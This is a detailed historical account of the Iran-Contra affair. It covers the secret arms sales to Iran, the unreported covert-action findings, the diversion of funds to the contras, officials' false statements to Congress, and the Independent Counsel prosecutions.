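The Senate committee had expected to hear of covert actions when the president signed a finding. Reagan had given his approval without signing one, so officials had nothing to report. The Arms Export Control Act also applied. Under the Act, a country that has bought American weapons may pass them on only if the United States could lawfully sell them to the new recipient itself. The Act also required reports on such transfers to the Speaker of the House and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In *President Reagan*, a chapter of his final report as Independent Counsel, Walsh saw no way to reconcile the Israeli sales with the Act.

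### The CIA's airline

In November the planners tried a larger trade. Israel would send Iran 80 HAWK anti-aircraft missiles, then 40 more once the remaining hostages were free. McFarlane put Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the NSC staff, in charge of the arrangements. He told North to keep each order for replacement missiles under $14 million, the amount at which the Pentagon had to report a foreign arms sale to Congress.

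A direct flight from Israel to Iran would have attracted attention, so the planners chose to route the missiles through a European country that the committees identified only as Country 15. Its officials became suspicious after a European arms dealer approached them, apparently with a bribe, and they asked the American embassy about "this strange case." The embassy knew nothing of the operation and answered that the shipment was unauthorized and contrary to US policy. When North's side pressed again, the foreign government asked for a diplomatic note describing the cargo and the route and stating that the purpose was to free American hostages, which was much of what the law entitled the intelligence committees to know. The planners refused, apparently because they did not want the facts on paper.

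North had meanwhile involved the CIA. On November 21 he asked Duane Clarridge, a senior CIA officer who had supervised the contra program, to help get clearance from Country 15. The next day Clarridge brought in a cargo airline that the CIA secretly owned. On November 23 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, learned of messages passing through the Agency's channels and warned that beyond passing messages "we could not be involved without a Finding." He testified that he did not yet know about the airline. On November 24 one of the airline's planes left Tel Aviv with 18 HAWKs, and it reached Tehran early the next day. The Iranians rejected the missiles, which could not reach high-flying Soviet reconnaissance planes although the middlemen had promised they would, and no hostage came home.

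Officials had agreed to describe the cargo as oil-drilling equipment. Clarridge testified that he did not remember learning before early 1986 that the cargo was missiles. But the CIA's chief in Country 15 testified that he had cabled Clarridge the truth on November 23, and three other officials supported his account. The committees noted in *Iran-Contra Affair* that this cable and one other were missing from an otherwise complete set of 78.

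### The finding that Poindexter tore up

The CIA had now flown missiles to Iran without the finding that the law required. Immediately after the flight, Stanley Sporkin, the CIA's general counsel, drafted a finding to cover it. Casey sent the draft to the White House and recommended that Reagan sign it. For days, McMahon repeatedly asked Vice Admiral John Poindexter about it. Poindexter was McFarlane's deputy and about to succeed him.

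Reagan signed the finding on December 5, 1985, at his daily national security briefing. It approved the HAWK flight after the fact, and its only stated aim was to trade arms for hostages. Poindexter at first recalled one or two other retroactive findings, but on reflection could not recall any. Sporkin's draft had contemplated delaying notice to Congress, and Walsh cites the signed finding to support his statement that Reagan ordered officials not to notify Congress.

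The CIA normally received a copy of every finding, but nobody copied this one, and McMahon knew of no other time that had happened. Paul Thompson, a Navy commander who was Poindexter's military assistant, kept the original in his safe. *Iran-Contra Affair* says that Poindexter had never been happy with the finding, because it gave no purpose beyond the trade and had skipped the usual review. This is probably why he let no copies out, although he did not put it that way. On the day Reagan signed it, Poindexter briefed Shultz by telephone on the Iran operation but did not mention the finding. Shultz told an aide afterward that he knew more than he had before and that they were "off to a good start."

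The finding stayed in the safe for almost a year. By November 21, 1986, the sales had been exposed and cabinet members disagreed about what had happened a year earlier. Attorney General Edwin Meese got Reagan's permission that day to establish the facts. That afternoon he telephoned Poindexter and asked him to have the documents ready for his staff. Poindexter asked Thompson to gather them, and Thompson brought in the envelopes from the safe later that day. As Poindexter remembered it, Thompson pulled out the December finding and said that "they'll have a field day with this." Poindexter read the finding, tore it up and put the pieces in the burn basket behind his desk. He believed North was in the room but was not certain.

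In testimony that Brown University has put online, Poindexter told the committees that he destroyed the finding to spare the president "significant political embarrassment." The press was accusing Reagan of having traded arms for hostages, and the finding gave the same impression. He agreed that Reagan had not authorized him to destroy it. The committees pointed out that destroying it also removed proof that the administration had known in 1985 about the HAWK shipment, a fact that Poindexter, Casey and North were trying to hide in the month he destroyed it. No other copy of the signed finding existed, so investigators had to rely on drafts and on the memories of those who had handled it.

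### Removing the reporting clause

Weinberger and Shultz argued against further sales at a White House meeting on December 7, and Weinberger went back to the Pentagon believing that "this baby had been strangled in its cradle." No one mentioned the HAWK flight or the finding, though McMahon, who knew of both, was in the room. On January 2, 1986, Amiram Nir, an adviser to Israel's prime minister, came to Washington with a new plan to send Iran 4,000 TOWs. Poindexter noted on the flight to see Reagan that they would need a finding, and that they were "already pregnant for 500," meaning the missiles Israel had shipped without a finding.

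That day North asked Sporkin for a broader finding than the December one. Over the next four days three people's drafts changed what the CIA director was to do about Congress:

| Draft | Instruction on Congress | Hostages |
|---|---|---|
| CIA staff lawyer, by January 3 | Report the finding to the intelligence committees (the standard clause) | Not mentioned |
| Sporkin, January 3 | Standard clause in brackets, with a new order above it to refrain from reporting until the president directs otherwise | Not mentioned |
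| North, evening of January 3 | Order to refrain only | Not mentioned |
| Text that Reagan signed, January 6 and 17 | Order to refrain only | Their release is the third of three purposes |

The staff lawyer knew nothing of the December finding and included the usual clause. Sporkin said that he put the two versions together to give the president a clear choice. By that evening North had removed one of them. North said that Poindexter had approved the change and that he assumed Reagan had too. The drafts suggest that Reagan never saw both clauses.

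Sporkin did get the hostages into the text. On January 5, at Casey's house, North objected that the State Department did not want them mentioned because it would not "look right." Sporkin replied that their release was too important to leave out, and Casey agreed. North also revised the covering memorandum for Reagan, removing a sentence that admitted Israel's sales technically violated the Arms Export Control Act and adding a recommendation that Reagan use his "constitutional" prerogative to withhold notice until he thought it appropriate.

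Poindexter showed Reagan the draft at the morning briefing on January 6, intending only to discuss it. Reagan did not realize this, so he read and signed it. The next day he met Shultz, Weinberger, Meese, Casey and others to debate the plan. Shultz and Weinberger objected strongly, unaware that he had already signed the draft.

### Getting around the arms export law

North's plan still had a legal problem. CIA lawyers concluded that Israel could not resell American missiles to Iran without US consent and notice to Congress, and that Iran was ineligible to receive them anyway. Officials in the Pentagon had already looked for a way around this. In December Glenn Rudd, a deputy director of its arms sales agency, had written a two-page paper called "Possibility for Leaks." He found no way to send the missiles under the Arms Export Control Act without telling Congress. The committees reported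 in *Iran-Contra Affair* that Richard Armitage, the assistant secretary who had requested the paper, told Rudd to destroy all drafts and put the only copy in his own safe.

In January Rudd suggested that they "go black." The Pentagon would sell the missiles to the CIA under the Economy Act, a law on transfers between government agencies, and the CIA would pass them to Iran under a finding. On January 16 Meese recommended direct sales by the United States, saying this would avoid the restrictions of the Arms Export Control Act, including its requirement to report to Congress. Weinberger said he wanted his lawyers to check the analysis. Casey soon told Sporkin that they had done so and agreed, but Weinberger later could not remember such a review or find anyone who had done it.

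Moving the sale to the CIA took it out of one reporting law and put it under another. The intelligence authorization for fiscal year 1986 had recently made any transfer by an intelligence agency of arms worth more than $1 million to an outside recipient a "significant anticipated intelligence activity," and the 1980 Act required notice of such activities. Sporkin wrote to Casey on January 15 that "the key issue in this entire matter" was whether anyone would report to Congress. One option he suggested was to wait until the operation had succeeded and then brief only the chairmen and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees. This would still have informed Congress, but it would have reached four people instead of eight, and too late for them to advise.

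Reagan chose not to notify anyone in Congress. On January 17 Poindexter briefed him orally from a new covering memorandum, which Reagan did not read, and he signed the finding again with two words added. He wrote in his diary, "I agreed to sell TOWs to Iran." The finding, as printed in the Associated Press' *Text of Reagan 'Finding' That OKd Arms Sale*, cites "extreme sensitivity and security risks," declares it "essential to limit prior notice," and directs the CIA director to "refrain from reporting this Finding to the Congress" until Reagan orders otherwise.

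The words "essential to limit prior notice" come from the Gang of Eight provision of the 1980 Act, which required notice to eight people. Reagan made the determination that permitted this limited notice but notified none of the eight. He could defend this only under the Act's last tier, which still required a timely report to both committees, and the finding set no date for that report.

Meese and Sporkin advised Reagan that he could lawfully withhold notice from all members of Congress. They argued that the last tier would be pointless unless presidents could sometimes give no prior notice, and that the Act's opening words made its requirements subject to his constitutional powers. In 1981 the previous attorney general, William French Smith, had also approved CIA arms transfers outside the export laws, but had advised that the intelligence committees must be told. Walsh thought the provision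 could more naturally be read as requiring notice to the eight congressional leaders, but he accepted that Meese's reading was not frivolous. The Justice Department produced its fuller defense only after the sales were exposed.

### The objectors and the reasons for secrecy

Shultz told Reagan on December 7 that the sales would wreck the policy of refusing deals with terrorists and would shock America's allies when they became public. Weinberger called the sales illegal. He also predicted that the secret would get out and that people in Iran and elsewhere who knew it could blackmail the United States. McMahon said he knew of no moderates in Iran to deal with, because Khomeini had killed most of them. By Shultz's account, Reagan answered the legal point by saying that Americans would never forgive him if he failed to free the hostages over a legal question, and Weinberger replied with a joke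 about visiting hours, apparently in prison.

Weinberger and Shultz continued to object and learned less and less. At a lunch on January 17, Shultz argued against what he thought was still only a proposal. Reagan approved it that day. Weinberger learned around January 18 that the president had decided to sell the missiles and that he must supply them, but he testified that nobody told him there was a finding. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had no say in the sales and was "startled" when he found out. Weinberger told him that the president "can do what he wants to do." The military then studied how the earlier sales had affected American defenses and the strategic balance in the Middle East, but only because Crowe directed it to.

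The Los Angeles Times' *Poindexter Shielded Iran Deal Details, Sources Say* reported in December 1986 that Poindexter had also told the intelligence specialists on his own staff not to examine the hostage issue. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that proposed findings normally went through several interagency groups, with written approval from senior officials, and that the Iran finding was the first in the Reagan years to skip them. One official believed its sponsors wanted to avoid the scrutiny that had killed one of Casey's earlier proposals. These accounts came from people who resented being excluded, but Poindexter later confirmed that at least the December finding had not gone through the usual review.

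The administration had a serious reason for secrecy. North warned repeatedly that the captors would kill the hostages if the trade collapsed, and Walsh called the president's wish to protect them "not a frivolous concern." The Republican minority on the committees also cited a "legitimate fear of leaks," in a passage that the National Security Archive has published.

The same Republicans did not think this justified the silence. They defended the president's power to withhold notice in rare cases but wrote that he had abused it in the Iran sales. In the Reagan Library copy of the lawyer's notes, they reject "a generalized fear that Congress might leak" as grounds for withholding notice, since a president could say the same of every covert action. Because they were the administration's strongest defenders in Congress, their judgment on this point carries more weight than the majority's.

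Secrecy also kept the plan from people who would have found fault with it. The January covering memorandum stressed Israeli fears that Iran was losing its war with Iraq. Shultz, Weinberger and McMahon testified that American intelligence assessments contradicted this. The intelligence committees received such assessments and, if notified of the plan, could have asked about the discrepancy.

### Seven deliveries and three hostages

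The January covering memorandum set a limit. If Iran did not secure the release of all the hostages after the first 1,000 TOWs, "further transfers would cease." The deliveries continued anyway:

| Delivery to Iran | Arms | Hostages released |
|---|---|---|
| August 20, 1985 | 96 TOWs from Israel | None |
| September 14 or 15, 1985 | 408 TOWs from Israel | Benjamin Weir |
| November 25, 1985 | 18 HAWKs from Israel, on the CIA's airline | None |
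| February 1986, in two loads | 1,000 TOWs from US stocks | None |
| May 1986 | First HAWK spare parts | None |
| August 4, 1986 | Remaining HAWK spare parts | Lawrence Jenco, July 26 |
| Late October 1986 | 500 TOWs from Israel, which the US replaced | David Jacobsen, November 2 |

In all, Iran received 2,004 TOWs, 18 HAWKs and, by Walsh's count, 240 spare parts. Walsh found that another 508 TOWs went to Israel in May 1986 to replace its earlier shipments to Iran, though the New World Encyclopedia's *Iran-Contra Affair* lists them as going to Iran. In October Israel received 500 more TOWs and sent Iran the older ones it had received in May.

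Iran had promised to get all the hostages released after the first 500 TOWs in February. None were released, and the administration delivered the next 500 within days. In May McFarlane, by then out of government, flew to Tehran with the first HAWK parts and refused to hand over the rest until every hostage was free. Two months later one hostage, Jenco, was released, and Reagan approved sending the rest of the parts. On July 29, days before they arrived, Nir told Vice President Bush that "we are dealing with the most radical elements." The January finding limited American support to Iranians who did not back terrorism against Americans and provided that it would end if they abandoned moderation, but nobody outside the operation was in a position to enforce that condition.

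In September and October 1986, while North negotiated with a new group of Iranians, kidnappers in Lebanon took three more Americans. One of the new Iranian negotiators told North's team that an official from the earlier talks had helped arrange Frank Reed's kidnapping to push the United States into another shipment. Fewer than half of the original seven hostages came home, and the number in captivity had not fallen by the end. The first deals were partly meant to free Buckley, but he was probably dead before Israel shipped any missiles. Jacobsen said after his release that Buckley had died in June 1985.

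Two private businessmen, retired Air Force Major General Richard Secord and his partner, Albert Hakim, handled the money. They collected about $16 million more from Iran than they paid the CIA for the weapons and spent on delivery, and North directed part of the surplus to the contras.

### Who knew

In January 1986 the administration decided that eight members of Congress should not know about the sales. By the time the operation ended, those who knew all or part of the story included:

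- in Israel, Prime Minister Shimon Peres, Defense Minister Yitzhak Rabin, Nir, Kimche and two arms dealers, Al Schwimmer and Yaacov Nimrodi
- in Iran, the officials who bargained for the missiles and the men, one of them apparently from the Revolutionary Guard, who unloaded the plane in November 1985
- in Country 15, by Secord's account, the prime minister and the foreign minister, who understood that HAWKs were to pass through on their way to Iran
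- air traffic controllers in another country, whom the CIA's pilot reportedly told that he was carrying military equipment
- Ghorbanifar, who owed money to Adnan Khashoggi, a Saudi businessman, and could repay him only if the sales went on
- Secord, Hakim, their associate Thomas Clines, and the crew of the CIA's airline

The comparison is starkest for Ghorbanifar. On January 11, six days before Reagan signed the final finding, a CIA polygraph operator concluded that Ghorbanifar had lied on 13 of 15 questions. A CIA officer called him "a fabricator" and recommended that the Agency have no dealings with him. When an analyst described him to Casey as a con man, Casey joked that he might be "a con man's con man." He remained the main channel to Tehran until the summer. The Iranian government also knew the whole secret, could reveal it at any time, and had an interest in keeping the United States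 negotiating.

The administration's fear of leaks from the eight congressional leaders looks selective, and it may have feared their objections at least as much. In November 1985 it had trusted the same eight with its aid to the Angolan rebels. Everyone on the list either needed the Iran trade to go ahead or had something to lose by its exposure, while a congressional leader who hated the trade might have wanted it to stop. But Shultz and Weinberger hated it too, and neither exposed it, though they had known about parts of it since the summer of 1985.

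### The exposure

According to the Levin Center, the Lebanese magazine *Ash Shiraa* reported on November 3, 1986, that the United States had been secretly selling arms to Iran. Jacobsen had come home the day before. By then 290 days had passed since the January 17 finding and 440 since the first Israeli shipment. The secret came out in the Middle East, where many of the people who knew it lived, and Congress learned of the operation from the press. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the finding began to circulate among government agencies only in late November.

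Members of Congress still received incomplete accounts. Poindexter briefed Reagan's senior advisers on the operation on November 10 and congressional leaders at the White House on November 12, and both times he left out the 1985 sales. Walsh concluded that Reagan had allowed Congress and the public to receive a false account that denied he had known of and authorized the Israeli shipments. Senior CIA officials also briefed congressional staff and denied that the Agency had helped before 1986, according to the Independent Counsel's *Conduct of CIA Officials in November 1986*. Casey testified to the intelligence committees on November 21, a few hours before Poindexter tore up the finding that covered the CIA's flight.

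The omission removed the part of the story that was hardest to defend. Reagan had a signed finding and the attorney general's advice for the 1986 sales. He had neither for the sales of August and September 1985, and the only finding for the November HAWK shipment was signed ten days after the plane landed. At a White House meeting on November 24, 1986, Meese said that the HAWK shipment might have been illegal, but that the president "didn't know" about it. Regan was at that meeting, and a year earlier in Geneva McFarlane had told him and Reagan that Israel was about to send 80 HAWKs to Iran. The American Presidency Project's *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) includes the committees' conclusion that Reagan himself had authorized the shipment.

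## Aid to the contras: false answers to Congress and the prosecutions

On November 25, 1986, Meese announced that some of the money from the Iran sales had gone to the contras. The day before, he had assured Reagan's advisers that the president had not known of the HAWK shipment. For two years, until October 1986, the law had barred American intelligence agencies from supporting the contras' war against Nicaragua's Sandinista government. Officials had hidden the Iran sales by saying nothing to Congress. But newspapers kept reporting on the contra operation and committees kept asking about it, so officials gave false answers to hide it.

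### The ban of October 1984

The Boland Amendment was a series of laws named after Edward Boland. *Iran/contra*, the section of Walsh's final report as Independent Counsel that covers the basic facts, describes the versions. The first, from December 1982, barred only spending "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua," so the CIA could keep paying the contras as long as it claimed another purpose. A year later, Congress capped the funding at $24 million.

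Congress imposed the ban in October 1984, after the outcry over the harbor mining. For fiscal year 1985, no money available to the CIA, the Pentagon "or any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities" could go to military or paramilitary operations in Nicaragua. The ban covered indirect support and applied regardless of purpose.

Congress began to relax the ban within a year. In August 1985 it approved $27 million in humanitarian aid, which the State Department had to administer instead of the CIA or the Pentagon. Late that year it let the CIA give the contras training and help with communications, and it let the State Department ask other governments for money. The House voted down a $100 million package in March 1986 but approved it in June, and the money became available that October. The administration was therefore asking Congress for contra aid during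 most of the time it was misleading Congress about the contras, and an honest answer could have lost it a close vote.

### Where the money came from

Reagan told McFarlane to keep the contras together "body and soul," and McFarlane gave the job to North. Walsh, as Independent Counsel, traced the money to four sources:

- Saudi Arabia: $32 million
- Taiwan: $2 million
- private American donors, through a tax-exempt foundation: about $1.7 million
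- profits from the Iran arms sales: about $4 million

The total was nearly $40 million over about two years, against the cap of $24 million for the last year before the ban.

Saudi Arabia began funding the contras before the ban took effect. In the spring of 1984 McFarlane told Prince Bandar, the Saudi ambassador, how worried Reagan was about a gap in the contras' funding, and a few days later Bandar offered $1 million a month. McFarlane put the news on a card in Reagan's daily briefing book, adding that nobody else knew. He recalled Reagan replying that they should make sure it stayed that way. King Fahd doubled the payments in February 1985.

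On June 25, 1984, Reagan's senior advisers debated whether they could ask foreign governments for money for the contras. Shultz quoted James Baker, then the White House chief of staff, as calling this an "impeachable offense." The group agreed to consult the attorney general, and McFarlane proposed that nobody approach another country until they had the attorney general's opinion. He did not mention that he had already secured money from the Saudis. Reagan, who also knew about the Saudi money, said that if the story got out, "we'll all be hanging by our thumbs in front of the White House." McFarlane took this as an order not to notify Congress, though not as an order to lie if Congress asked. The next day, Attorney General Smith advised that other countries could fund the contras with their own money if they did not expect the United States to repay them.

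North also built a supply line. At an all-night meeting in Miami in June 1985, he told the contras' leaders that Secord would from then on buy and deliver their weapons. Secord hired crews and acquired aircraft, which flew from Ilopango air base in El Salvador and could use a secret airstrip in Costa Rica. When the State Department began sending humanitarian supplies, some of the same crews flew both those and North's weapons. The administration also rewarded governments that helped. In February 1985 Reagan approved a plan to speed up aid to Honduras, where the contras had most of their camps.

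About a quarter of the roughly $16 million surplus from the Iran sales went to the contras through Secord and Hakim's companies, known as the Enterprise. This transfer became known as the diversion. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi point out that nobody even drafted a finding for it. Poindexter testified that he approved the diversion without telling Reagan, while North testified that he believed Reagan had approved it. Walsh found no direct evidence that Reagan knew, but he doubted that Reagan would have tolerated Iran's broken promises in 1986 without knowing that the sales were funding the contras.

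### The claim that the ban did not cover the NSC staff

The legal theory behind North's operation was that the ban did not apply to the National Security Council because the council was not an intelligence agency. The President's Intelligence Oversight Board, a White House advisory panel, reached this conclusion, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). The theory had some basis, since the council exists to advise the president and the law did not name it. But the ban covered any "entity" involved in intelligence activities, and North was running a covert supply operation from the council's offices.

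Few of the people involved held to the theory consistently. McFarlane testified that he believed the ban did restrict his staff. Elliott Abrams, the assistant secretary of state for inter-American affairs, told congressional investigators that this was his "working assumption" too, according to the Office of Independent Counsel's chapter on him. In December 1986 Charles Cooper, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, defended the first Israeli missile shipments to Iran by arguing that the council clearly was an intelligence agency under the National Security Act. Meese, his superior, testified the next year that it "certainly" was not one. An office can count as an intelligence agency under one law and not under another, but here each answer was the one that made the operation in question lawful.

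The theory also threatened the duty to notify Congress. The 1980 Act requires reports from the heads of "departments, agencies, and other entities" involved in intelligence activities, nearly the same wording as the ban. If the ban did not cover the NSC staff, the ordinary reporting duty arguably did not either, and a president could avoid both by moving an operation into the White House.

The foreign money was easier to defend, because the ban limited the use of American funds. Walsh conceded that even a statute restricting a president's dealings with foreign heads of state might be questionable. Neither argument applied to the CIA officers who helped the contras. Joseph Fernandez, the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica, had his staff send information on drop zones to contra forces, and another officer, James Adkins, ordered CIA pilots to carry lethal supplies to them. Walsh concluded that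 the support for the contras had violated the Boland Amendment.

When Congress asked what the NSC staff was doing, officials denied the facts, though they could have given Congress their theory if they had trusted it.

### McFarlane's letters, autumn 1985

In the summer of 1985 newspapers reported that North was advising the contras and raising money for them. On August 16 Michael Barnes, who chaired the House subcommittee on the Western Hemisphere, wrote to McFarlane. He asked whether the NSC staff had influenced the rebels' tactics, put them in touch with donors or helped organize their efforts, and requested all documents on North's contacts with their leaders. Hamilton sent McFarlane a similar letter four days later for the House intelligence committee. Hamilton had also asked Casey, who had encouraged North to take over the operation. Casey answered that he was not "in a position to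 answer in any authoritative way" and referred Hamilton to McFarlane.

In the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Robert C. McFarlane*, Walsh describes the documents McFarlane had when he replied to Congress. Paul Thompson had searched the NSC's official files, but not North's office, and picked out six memoranda from North that McFarlane called the "problem documents." One described a purchase of Chinese anti-aircraft missiles for the contras under false Guatemalan papers. Another proposed seizing or sinking a ship carrying weapons to the Sandinistas. A third suggested asking the Saudis for $25 million to $30 million more, and McFarlane had written "doubtful" beside the idea. The last, from May 1985, mentioned contra operations "in response to guidance" and said that deliveries of lethal supplies would continue.

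On September 5 McFarlane wrote to Hamilton that nobody on his staff had broken the letter or spirit of the law. "We did not solicit funds or other support for military or paramilitary activities," he wrote, adding that they had offered no tactical advice. He sent Barnes nearly the same denials a week later and repeated them in person to members of both intelligence committees. On October 7, in written answers to further questions, he said that North had not helped move supplies to the contras. His one admission, which Acoco reported that month in *White House helped Contras after ban*, was that he had given the rebels political guidance, which he said the law allowed.

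North told Alan Fiers, who ran the CIA's Central American Task Force, that McFarlane had "just perjured himself for me." McFarlane later called his answers "too categorical" but denied lying, saying he had thought Congress was concerned mainly with fundraising. That defense is weak because Barnes had also asked about tactics, and McFarlane had arranged the Saudi money.

Barnes nearly saw some of the evidence. On October 17 McFarlane showed him a stack of papers at the White House, described them as the relevant documents and said they could not leave the building. Barnes did not stay to read them, but asked McFarlane to send them to the House intelligence committee, which had secure storage. McFarlane never replied.

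### North in the Situation Room, August 1986

New press reports in June 1986 led to a second inquiry while the House was debating the $100 million. Representative Ron Coleman had introduced a resolution directing the president to hand over information on the NSC staff's contacts with the contras and their suppliers. Poindexter, now national security adviser, answered that his staff was complying with "both the spirit and letter" of the Boland Amendment. Members of the House intelligence committee then asked to question North.

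Eleven members of Congress met North in the White House Situation Room on August 6. They asked about reports that he had raised money for the contras and given them military advice, and about his dealings with two private Americans, Robert Owen and John Singlaub, a retired Army general. North denied the fundraising and the advice. He said his contacts with Owen were no more than casual, and he denied any contact with Singlaub in the previous 20 months.

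In fact Owen was North's courier to the contra leaders, and North had maneuvered the State Department into hiring him for its aid program. North had also arranged for Singlaub to meet South Korean officials about money for the contras. The committee was satisfied, and Coleman's resolution died. When Poindexter learned what North had told the members, he sent North a message that read "Well done." North told the congressional investigators in 1987 that Poindexter had not specifically told him to lie, according to testimony published by Brown University. At North's trial two years later, his own lawyer asked whether he had told the members the truth, and he answered "No," according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Admits Lies to Congress on Contra Aid*.

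Three weeks after that meeting, North had breakfast with officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA who coordinated policy on Central America. He listed what he was doing for the contras, including making cash payments to their leaders. When he asked whether he should continue, Fiers said yes.

### After the crash, October 1986

On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan troops shot down one of the Enterprise's cargo planes, which was carrying weapons to the contras. The only survivor, an American named Eugene Hasenfus, said in captivity that he was working for the CIA and that a CIA officer called Max Gomez helped look after the crews in El Salvador. On October 8 a reporter asked Reagan whether the United States had been involved. Poindexter had assured Reagan that it had not, and Reagan said no. Congressional committees wanted to know who had sent the plane and who Gomez was.

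Abrams, Fiers and Clair George, the CIA's deputy director for operations, spoke for the administration. They correctly told the committees that Hasenfus did not work for the CIA, but claimed not to know who Gomez was, who was paying for the flights or whether any American officials were involved. Fiers testified in 1987 that he had kept silent at the witness table while Abrams and George misled the House intelligence committee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knew of Contra Air Drops, Kept Silent, CIA Aide Says*.

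Fiers knew all of it. Gomez was Felix Rodriguez, a former CIA operative whom North had recruited. In the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Alan D. Fiers, Jr*, Walsh recounts a quarrel at Ilopango that February, when Fiers told Rodriguez he could not send a cargo plane to Honduras. Rodriguez said North had approved it, called North and handed Fiers the phone. Fiers later explained that he and George had lied to "keep the spotlight off the White House."

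Abrams was also asked about foreign money. In the summer of 1986 the administration had obtained a pledge from Brunei. In The Dartmouth's *Abrams remembers Iran-Contra* (2000), he defended his answer by saying that the committee had asked whether anyone had given money, and Brunei had not yet paid. He said he would have had to say yes if the committee had asked about pledges. He and Shultz then decided that he should tell the committee's chairman privately about the pledge, but Shultz told him not to name the country. Like Casey's sentence about the mines, Abrams's answer may have been accurate word for word, but it left the committee with a false belief.

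On October 17, twelve days after the crash, Congress released the $100 million. Walsh's judgment on the denials was that they "worked."

### The prosecutions

A panel of federal judges appointed Walsh in December 1986. He charged 14 people, and their cases appear in the Office of Independent Counsel's *Summary of Prosecutions*:

| Defendant | Charge | Outcome in court | Later reversal or pardon |
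|---|---|---|---|
| Robert McFarlane, national security adviser until 1985 | Withholding information from Congress | Pleaded guilty, 1988; probation and a $20,000 fine | Pardoned |
| John Poindexter, his successor | Conspiracy, obstruction, false statements | Convicted on all five counts, 1990; six months in prison | Appeals court reversed, 1991 |
| Oliver North, NSC staff | Twelve counts, mainly obstruction, false statements and destroying documents | Convicted on three counts, 1989; suspended sentence and a $150,000 fine | Appeals court set aside, 1990 |
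| Elliott Abrams, State Department | Withholding information from Congress | Pleaded guilty, 1991; two years' probation | Pardoned |
| Alan Fiers, CIA | Withholding information from Congress | Pleaded guilty, 1991; one year's probation | Pardoned |
| Clair George, CIA | Perjury, false statements, obstruction | Mistrial, then convicted on two counts, December 1992 | Pardoned before sentencing |
| Duane Clarridge, CIA | Perjury and false statements about the HAWK shipment | No trial | Pardoned |
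| Caspar Weinberger, defense secretary | Obstruction, perjury, false statements | No trial | Pardoned |
| Joseph Fernandez, CIA | Obstruction and false statements | Judge dismissed the case, 1989, because the attorney general withheld classified evidence | None |
| Richard Secord | False statements to Congress | Pleaded guilty, 1989; two years' probation | None |
| Albert Hakim | Supplementing North's salary | Pleaded guilty, 1989; two years' probation | None |
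| Thomas Clines | Tax offenses | Convicted, 1990; 16 months in prison | None |
| Carl Channell and Richard Miller, fundraisers | Conspiracy to defraud the government through a tax-exempt group | Pleaded guilty, 1987; two years' probation | None |

For nine of the 14 defendants, the table lists only offenses of deceiving Congress or other investigators, or conspiring to do so. North's case involved both deception and money, and the other four involved only money. The underlying policy mattered little to the charges. Weinberger, for example, had opposed the Iran sales as illegal, but he faced trial over what he told investigators about them. Clines was the only defendant to serve a prison sentence, for underreporting his income.

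Some of the legal rulings helped Congress. In *United States v. Oliver L. North*, Walsh's Office of Independent Counsel reports that Judge Gerhard Gesell held that an informal, unsworn committee briefing could count as a proceeding under the obstruction law, and that the law against false statements covered letters to committees. But the jury acquitted North on all five counts that concerned McFarlane's letters and the August 1986 meeting, although he had admitted lying at that meeting. He argued that his superiors had approved his actions and that he had never thought them unlawful. The jury did convict him of helping to obstruct Congress in November 1986, destroying documents and accepting a home security system from Secord.

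### Why the North and Poindexter convictions fell

In 1987 the committees investigating Iran-Contra wanted North and Poindexter to testify, but both could refuse under the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. The committees gave them use immunity, which compels a witness to testify but forbids prosecutors to use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against that witness. Walsh had warned the committees that this might make convictions impossible. The hearings were televised nationally.

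Walsh kept his staff away from North's testimony, and Gesell excluded jurors who remembered any of it. The appeals court accepted that neither the prosecutors nor the jury had used it. But the trial witnesses had been free to watch it, and Gesell had only warned them to testify from their own knowledge. In July 1990 the court ruled two to one that this warning was not enough. If a witness had used North's testimony to refresh a memory or organize an account, that also counted as forbidden use. The prosecution would have to show, line by line if necessary, that this had not happened.

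McFarlane, one of the main witnesses, testified at a 1991 hearing that North's appearance before Congress had "colored" his own trial testimony. Walsh then agreed to drop the case. Another panel reversed Poindexter's convictions that November on the same ground. Chief Judge Patricia Wald, who dissented in North's case, wrote that the new standard made it "virtually impossible" to try anyone who had testified to Congress under immunity.

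The committees had reason to hurry, since the public and Congress needed to know quickly what the president had done, but their haste did serious harm. Walsh wrote in the Office of Independent Counsel's *Concluding Observations* that prosecutors usually grant immunity to a witness who can incriminate someone more important, and that North and Poindexter had incriminated only themselves.

### No charge for failing to notify

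Walsh charged nobody with failing to report a finding to Congress. In his chapter on Reagan, where he considered the question most fully, he concluded that there was no crime to charge because the duty to notify carried no criminal penalty. Neither did the Arms Export Control Act or Reagan's own executive order on covert action, which Reagan had also failed to follow.

A breach could be a crime only under the general conspiracy law, if people agreed to use deceit to evade a civil statute or obstruct the government's work. Walsh thought this did not fit Reagan's decision, because Reagan had relied on Meese's advice and the hostages' safety gave him a plausible motive for secrecy. Walsh called the notice provision "poor support for criminal prosecution." He wrote that impeachment was the remedy for a president who secretly sought foreign money for a purpose Congress had rejected.

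Walsh came nearest to prosecuting the evasion itself when he charged North, Poindexter, Secord and Hakim with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceitfully running a covert action in defiance of legal controls. Gesell upheld the charge despite a Justice Department brief supporting North. But North was entitled to use certain classified evidence in his defense, and the intelligence agencies refused to release it. Walsh argued unsuccessfully that much of the information was already public, and in January 1989 he dropped the charge. Under the law on classified evidence, no court could review the attorney general's decision to withhold it, so the executive branch could stop a prosecution of its own officials by keeping the evidence secret.

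Officials who broke the duty to notify thus ran less legal risk by keeping quiet than by answering questions. McFarlane was charged over his answers to Barnes and Hamilton, who had written to him after reading newspaper stories. During the same months he helped start the Iran sales, which Congress had not heard of, but Walsh did not charge him over them. Even Poindexter's destruction of the 1985 finding went uncharged, because he had described it only in his immunized testimony and Walsh did not learn of it until North's trial.

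### The political price

Defenders of the system can point to heavy political damage as well as the prosecutions. Reagan fired North, and Poindexter lost his post. Reagan's approval rating fell sharply, and televised hearings took up much of the following summer. Because of his links to the affair, the Senate did not confirm Robert Gates, Casey's deputy, as CIA director. By August 1987, as Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi describe, the pressure had led Reagan to promise Congress faster notice in most cases. A president who remembered these events would have good reason to worry about exposure.

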